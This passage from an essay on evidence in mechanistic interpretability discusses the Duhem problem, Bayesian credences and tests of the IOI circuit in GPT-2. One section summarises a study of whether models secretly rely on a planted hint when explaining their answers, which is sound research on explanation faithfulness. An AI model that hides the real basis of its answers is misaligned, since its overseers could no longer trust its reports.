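| Patient has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
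| Patient does not | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The result favours tuberculosis by a likelihood ratio of about 500 if the kit came from Madison and 198 if it came from Middleton. It is hardly evidence about the kit, because it favours Madison by a ratio of 1.007 if the patient is ill and Middleton by 2.5 if he is not. The same observation can therefore be strong evidence about a hypothesis and weak evidence about an auxiliary assumption, and we can show this without saying how probable either was beforehand.

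This works because every combination in the table gives the result a definite probability, based on trials. "Newton's theory is false" does not give the Moon's acceleration a definite probability, so the method cannot replace Dorling's estimate of 1/50. It can only compare Newton's theory with particular rivals.

Dietrich and Honenberger conclude that Duhem was right about the *logical* version of the problem, in which we know only that the premises together led to a false prediction. The proposed solutions apply to an *epistemic* version, in which we also know something about the premises. Dorling adds priors and likelihoods, Mayo adds separate tests, and Sober adds trial data. Even Strevens's rule adds priors, and it divides the blame equally between two independent premises that start out equally probable. A researcher whose circuit explains less than she expected therefore needs to know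 more about her premises than that they failed together.

### The premises behind a faithfulness test

The prediction that a circuit will match the full model depends on at least four premises:

| Premise | A check on that premise |
|---|---|
| The metric tracks the behaviour | Score the same runs in other ways |
| The ablation removes only the intended information | Use replacement values that should leave the answer unchanged |
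| The named heads do the work | Measure their contributions in the intact model |
| Nothing else matters | Switch other components back on and compare with random additions |

Suppose the four premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.8. If we learn only that at least one is false, Strevens's rule lowers each to about 0.66, so the failure is only weak evidence against the claim about the named heads. But if separate checks had first raised the other three premises to 0.99, the same failure would lower that claim from 0.8 to about 0.11. Mayo's separate tests are therefore useful in Bayesian terms too, because they make a failure count more heavily against the claim we care about.

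The first two checks should be done before the other two, which rely on a metric and usually on an ablation. To check the metric, we can look at which name the circuit gives the higher logit, as well as the size of the difference. Despite its shortfall of 13%, the IOI circuit nearly always chooses the right name when the full model does. If the behaviour being explained is choosing the right name, most of the shortfall is not a failure. The metric can also miss a failure, because the logit difference compares only two names. A circuit could score 100% while giving some third word a higher logit than either.

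To check the ablation, we can replace the outside heads' outputs with their outputs on a sentence that has the same template and the same names in the same order, but a different place and object. These outputs carry the same information about the names, so the score should barely change, whichever heads the model relies on. If it drops, mixing two runs lowers the score by itself. This check would not detect harm caused by averaging over different names. We can also ablate the circuit along with the outside heads and see whether any preference remains. In the example about athletes, resampling the whole model made it wrong every time, so a circuit tested that way would have had to overcome false information. We should not blame its members for the resulting shortfall.

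No ablation removes exactly the intended information, so the second premise, taken strictly, is always false. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that auxiliary hypotheses are tools, which we should judge by their reliability instead of their truth. That standard is better here, because an ablation is good enough if its side effects are small compared with the shortfall we want to explain. We can also measure reliability on cases where we know the answer. Sober notes that Galileo tested his telescope on the flags of distant ships before he relied on it for Jupiter's moons. We can similarly test a circuit-finding method on a transformer compiled from a written program.

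The ablation seems to account for some of the missing 13%. The same 26 heads scored higher when Zhang and colleagues averaged over more sentences, although they also used a different formula, which may also have raised the score.

To check that the named heads do what the explanation claims, we should measure what they contribute in the normal run, using direct effects for the name movers and path patching for the heads that feed them. Removing them from the full model is a less reliable check, because to interpret the result we have to assume that the rest of the model goes on as before. That assumption was false when Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, so the small drop in the logit difference does not refute the claim that these heads copy the name.

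We can check whether components outside the circuit matter by switching them back on. In the toy network, adding D to the circuit of A and C removes the shortfall. A researcher who tries enough additions will usually find some that raise the score, so the test is severe only if she compares them with random additions of the same size. When Zhang and colleagues extended the IOI circuit to reproduce more of the model's mistakes, their chosen additions did much better than random ones. This is good evidence that the original circuit failed to reproduce those mistakes because it was missing heads.

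### A premise that was never probable

When an explanation is partial, the claim that nothing else matters is improbable from the start, so a shortfall is only weak evidence against the parts the explanation names. Suppose the claim that the named heads produce the behavior has a probability of 0.8, the claim that nothing else matters has a probability of 0.1, and we trust the metric and the ablation. If the circuit falls short, Strevens's rule lowers the probability of the first claim only to 0.78, because the researcher can blame the unnamed parts for any shortfall.

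The rule also treats recoveries of 87% and 20% the same way, since both refute the prediction of a perfect match. Before the test, a researcher can avoid this by replacing the improbable premise with one she believes. She might assume that the heads outside the circuit account for at most a fifth of the score. A result of 87% would then agree with her prediction, and 60% would count against her account of the named heads.

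Even a precise prediction can succeed because two errors cancel. If the toy network had another component that lowered the score by 3, the full network would score 12. The circuit of A and C would then have a faithfulness of 100%, even though it omits D and the new component. The size of a shortfall is therefore a poor measure of how much is wrong with an explanation.

The faulty premise may also be missing from the list. Dietrich and Honenberger describe a case that the philosopher Lindley Darden studied. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot crossed yellow mice that each carried one factor for yellow and one for another colour. Mendel's theory predicted three yellow offspring for every one of another colour, but he found about 2.55, and none of the yellow offspring bred true. Cuénot and Thomas Hunt Morgan each proposed changes to the theory's account of germ cells. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little instead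 questioned the unstated assumption that all the offspring were equally likely to survive. They proposed that embryos with two yellow factors died, and the litters were indeed smaller than usual.

The details of a failure can help expose an unstated premise. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit scored consistently higher on sentences that name the subject first than on those that name the indirect object first. A researcher who reports a single faithfulness score assumes that the model handles both kinds of sentence in the same way, and could check this by finding a circuit for each word order and testing it on sentences with the other order.

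## How much to believe each claim in a circuit explanation

We can accept that head 9.9 copies names in GPT-2 small and still doubt that the 26-head circuit is complete. A circuit explanation makes several kinds of claim, and each needs its own evidence:

| Kind of claim | Example from the IOI circuit | Evidence likely if it is true and unlikely if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Head 9.9 takes part | Ablating it changes the logit difference more than ablating similar heads |
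| Role | Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to | It would raise the logit of any name it attended to, which most heads would not |
| Connection | The S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries | Patching only that connection moves the name movers' attention and lowers the score |
| Nothing else matters | No component outside the circuit contributes | A determined search for such components finds none |
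| Scope | The account holds on other inputs | It correctly predicts when the model will fail on new sentences |

Inclusion probabilities concern only the first row. A role claim has two parts, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls vehicle and content. The vehicle is the part of the network that carries some information, and the content is what the information is about. A researcher can be right about one and wrong about the other.

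### Swapping activations

Chan and colleagues introduced *causal scrubbing* in 2022 to test hypotheses about what information each component of a network carries. If a component carries only one piece of information, its outputs on any two inputs that agree on that information should be interchangeable. We swap such outputs wherever the hypothesis allows and measure how much the loss rises. A large rise refutes the hypothesis, but a small rise is only weak support if the hypothesis allowed few swaps. For example, the hypothesis that every detail of the input matters allows no swaps, so it always passes.

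An experiment by Wang and colleagues on the S-inhibition heads follows similar logic. These heads turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and they could do so by passing on where that name first occurred (the *position signal*) or which name it is (the *token signal*). Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences and measured the average logit difference:

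| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| A random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Putting a random name in the token signal lowered the score to 2.45, so the heads don't carry only position. Position still matters more than the token signal, because reversing position alone made the model prefer the wrong name.

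They then looked for the source of the position signal. They replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate token heads with outputs from sentences where the position was different. This lowered the score by at least 88% as much as the same replacement in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. So the position-only hypothesis nearly holds for these earlier heads. The token signal probably reaches the S-inhibition heads by another route, perhaps directly from the second "John", which those heads attend to.

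In *causal abstraction*, a researcher tests whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. She first matches each variable in the algorithm to some of the network's activations. Then, in an *interchange intervention*, she runs both on one input, but sets a variable to the value it takes on a second input and replaces the matching activations with those from the network's run on that second input. She then compares the network's answer with the algorithm's. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage of interventions after which the two answers match (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*).

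For IOI, the variable might be whether the repeated name came first or second. Reversing it changes the algorithm's answer from "Mary" to "John", and the network's answer should change too. Low accuracy refutes the proposed match. 100% accuracy shows that the algorithm describes the network under the interventions tried, but another algorithm might do so equally well. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline, because if half of the interventions should leave the answer unchanged, intervening on activations that have no effect on the answer can still give 50% accuracy.

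If an explanation is right, the swaps made in scrubbing should not affect the model's answer, while those made in interchange interventions should usually change it in a particular way. The S-inhibition heads show why we need both kinds of test. Reversing their position signal changes the model's preference as predicted, but they fail the test of whether they carry only position information.

### Statistical tests of a circuit

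Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests:

| Test | Requirement | What a failure refutes | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | The circuit and the model perform alike | How large the differences are, since big errors in both directions can balance |
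| Independence | With the circuit ablated, the model's scores are unrelated to its normal scores | All the task information passes through the circuit | Any relation too weak for the test to detect |
| Minimality | Removing any edge matters more than removing most edges from randomly added paths | Every edge is needed | Whether important edges are missing |

Two circuits from compiled programs passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing code documentation passed only minimality. The other two, including IOI, failed all three. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges could be removed without making it less faithful.

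An edge can fail the minimality test and still take part in the behaviour. In the toy circuit of A, B and C, for example, A would fail this test, although it passed Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion, which lets the experimenter remove other components first.

Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with random ones. The IOI circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and ablating it did more harm than ablating random circuits of the same size. This is good evidence that the circuit's members, taken together, matter for the task. But when the replacement values came from altered sentences, ablating the whole model did less harm than ablating the IOI circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the harm from an ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

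As with faithfulness, every result would stay the same if we exchanged the descriptions of the name movers and the induction heads.

### The IOI evidence, claim by claim

The evidence is strongest for the role of the name movers. All three have *copy scores* above 95% in a test of whether they copy names in general, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test assumes full attention to the name, so Wang and colleagues also measured where the heads attend. On IOI sentences, the name movers give the right name an average attention of 0.59, and the more they attend to a name, the more they write in the direction of its logit (a correlation above 0.81). The negative name movers score 98% on a corresponding test of whether they lower the logit of the name they attend to, compared with 12% for an average head.

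The evidence for a head's role can be much stronger for some heads in a class than for others. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five heads in the model that behave most like induction heads on random repeated sequences. Head 5.8 is in the same class, but its attention to the expected word on IOI sentences is below 0.1. Among the duplicate token heads, 0.1 and 3.0 score in the top three on random sequences. Head 0.10 fails that test, although it does attend to earlier occurrences of repeated names in ordinary text. We should assign a separate credence to each head's role, because a single credence for the whole class would be too low for 5.5 and too high for 5.8.

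Ablating any one MLP block after the first makes little difference, but ablating all eleven together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The attention heads therefore don't do the task without those blocks, which counts against the claim that only the heads matter. The result doesn't show what the blocks do. They may simply keep the residual stream in a form that later heads can use.

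To test the algorithm on new inputs, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the indirect object. For example, they put "Mary had a good day" between the sentence that introduces John and Mary and the one in which John gives something to her. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, the second "Mary" should cause errors.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
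| Ordinary IOI sentences | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| With an extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| With an extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The second row, the control, shows that an added sentence does no harm by itself, so the rise to 23.4% is strong evidence that the model uses repetition. But it is weak evidence about which heads detect the repetition, because we would expect the same result whichever heads detected it.

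The test is also evidence that the algorithm is incomplete. When both names occur twice, the three steps remove both, leaving no name to output. The model still prefers the right name 76.6% of the time, so it must be using something else as well, such as the order or number of mentions. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens on these sentences.

### Parts that looked confirmed for the wrong reason

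An experiment can produce exactly the predicted effect even if the network never normally uses the part being tested. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with *subspace patching*, which copies only the component of an activation that lies along a chosen direction.

In their smallest example, a network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x, and the information travels through the third value, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always 0.

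Suppose we run the network on 1, which gives (1, 0, 1), and patch from a run on 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. If we instead patch along the direction that weights the first two values equally, their sum changes to 5, as in the other run, while their difference stays at 1. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The first value can't affect the output, but the difference in it between the two runs has pushed the second value away from 0, where it always stays in normal use.

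Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in an MLP block of GPT-2 small that lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They trained a direction to carry the position signal and compared it with one trained in the residual stream:

| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP block | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the block's output | 13.5% |
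| The whole MLP block | −8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The more effective part of that direction, after a similar split | 127.5% |

The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that the block carries the position signal. Patching the whole block slightly raised the logit difference, and most of the direction's effect depended on a part with no connection to the output. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. If so, a successful patch is likely whether or not the block carries the signal, and it should hardly change our confidence that the block does. The claim was right that GPT-2 uses a position signal but wrong about what carries it.

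Wu and colleagues reply that such directions are facts about how a network represents things, so the word "illusion" is misleading. They also argue that the check for illusions rejects genuine directions. In the small network, the part of the third value's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part alone raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

This figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. If we rescale it to length 1, the output reaches 5, but the illusory direction also gives 5, because only one direction in this network is connected to the output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine one gives. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check fails in this example, although it separates the two directions in GPT-2.

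They also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer on at most 4.2% of sentences, so by interchange accuracy there was no effect that needed explaining. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components can share a signal, and three with an effect this large would together change the answer. That is a good reason to look for partial effects, but these need stricter controls because a component can change the logit difference without carrying the signal.

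*What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026) tests controls of this kind on a different question: when a model explains an answer it has given, does it use the information that caused the answer? Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a certain wrong option. In three models this cue raised the choice of that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Three kinds of evidence then suggested that the models also used the cue while explaining their answers, and each failed its control:

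- **Localisation.** A few components carried 2.42 times as much of the effect as random components of the same kinds and layers. On a separate set of questions the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2, and the effect was too small relative to its spread.
- **Transfer.** Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the model's output by 0.194. Activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189.
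- **A direction for the cue.** In Llama-3.2-3B, a direction that predicted the cue almost perfectly had a larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect.

The last control is the most instructive because the claim would have passed the usual comparison with a random direction. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as one control's edit and twelve times as large as the other's. The paper concludes only that the models' use of the cue when explaining themselves is "not established", which does not mean that they ignore it.

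### Two updates with assumed numbers

In the following table, we use experimental results to update the probabilities of one role claim and of the claim that heads outside the IOI circuit contribute little (a moderate version of the claim that nothing else matters). The results are real, but we assumed every probability.

| Claim | Result | Credence before | Probability if true | Probability if false | Credence after |
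|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 copies names | Copy score above 95% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Head 9.9 copies names | Its output follows its attention | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Other heads contribute little | Faithfulness of 87% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Other heads contribute little | Greedy search finds a gap of 3.09 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The 0.05 in the first row is the assumed chance that a head with some other role would pass the copying test. We can't derive it from the average head's score of below 20%, because a few heads that copy nearly everything and many that copy nothing could produce that average. To estimate it, we would count how many heads with other roles score above 95%.

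The second result adds little because it is not independent of the first. A head that raises the logit of any name it attends to will usually write more strongly when it attends more, so treating the two results as unrelated would count much of the same evidence twice.

In the third row, the faithfulness result adds little support for the claim, because a circuit can score 87% while missing heads that are redundant or that cancel out. The greedy search, which found the circuit's completeness failures, was far more likely to expose missing heads. If we assume that the search had a 0.95 probability of finding no gap if the claim is true and 0.40 if it is false, finding no gap would have raised the credence only from 0.44 to 0.65. A single search can remove most of the support for a claim that nothing else matters, but building that support takes many searches.

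### When simplicity and unity count

Sometimes two explanations fit the tests about equally well. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two groups of researchers who explained the same model with incompatible mechanisms. It proposes choosing between explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that reliably indicate truth.

One virtue is *co-explanation*, which measures how well an explanation E connects separate observations:

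co-explanation = log [ P(all the observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ]

Suppose E gives each of two observations a probability of 0.5 but implies that they occur together or not at all. The probability of both occurring is then 0.5, while the product of their individual probabilities is 0.25, so the co-explanation is log 2. A rival that treats them as independent gives a probability of 0.25 to both occurring, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of E. This unity should raise our credence in E, but the likelihoods already include it, so adding a bonus would count it twice. A real example is the claim that head 10.7 suppresses copying, which accounts for both its behaviour on ordinary text and its negative effect on the IOI task. Two separate claims about its role would leave these observations unconnected.

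Simplicity is harder to justify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The number of entities depends on how we divide the network, and Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct division. Training also doesn't have to produce a mechanism with few parts. For IOI, a preference for fewer heads would have favoured the 13-head circuit, which did worse on most of the completeness tests.

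We have a better reason to penalise exceptions that a researcher adds after a failure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *hard to vary* if no small change to it improves

log accuracy − complexity

where accuracy is the probability the explanation gives to the data. Suppose the IOI algorithm gains the clause "except when both names occur twice". If stating the clause takes 10 bits and it makes the data 64 times as probable, it gains 6 bits of accuracy and the total falls by 4. The clause would become worth its cost if it also predicted the model's choices on new sentences. Simplicity can therefore raise a credence when it means that the explanation had fewer chances to fit the data by adjustment, or when simpler explanations have more often been right about networks whose mechanisms we know.

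### The objection from false precision

Nobody can defend a credence of 0.95 rather than 0.90 in the role of head 9.9, and the second decimal place suggests a measurement that no one has made. If the prior ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and the likelihood ratio from 5 to 50, the credence ranges from 0.56 to 0.995.

The ranking of the two claims does not change, however. If the prior for the claim that other heads contribute little ranges from 0.1 to 0.6, and the combined likelihood ratio from 1/50 to 1/2, the credence lies between 0.002 and 0.43, below the whole range for head 9.9. Two claims with overlapping ranges, such as those about the roles of heads 9.6 and 9.9, should stay unranked.

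Likelihood ratios are easier to defend than credences because they don't require a prior for the claim under test, and experiments can replace some of the guesses with measurements. Running the copying test on heads with other roles would estimate its false positive rate, and fitting directions to scrambled labels would give a similar estimate for a claim about a direction. These estimates cover only the alternatives that someone has thought to test. Before Makelov and colleagues described their illusion, a researcher could have compared a trained direction with random ones and reported a large likelihood ratio in good faith.
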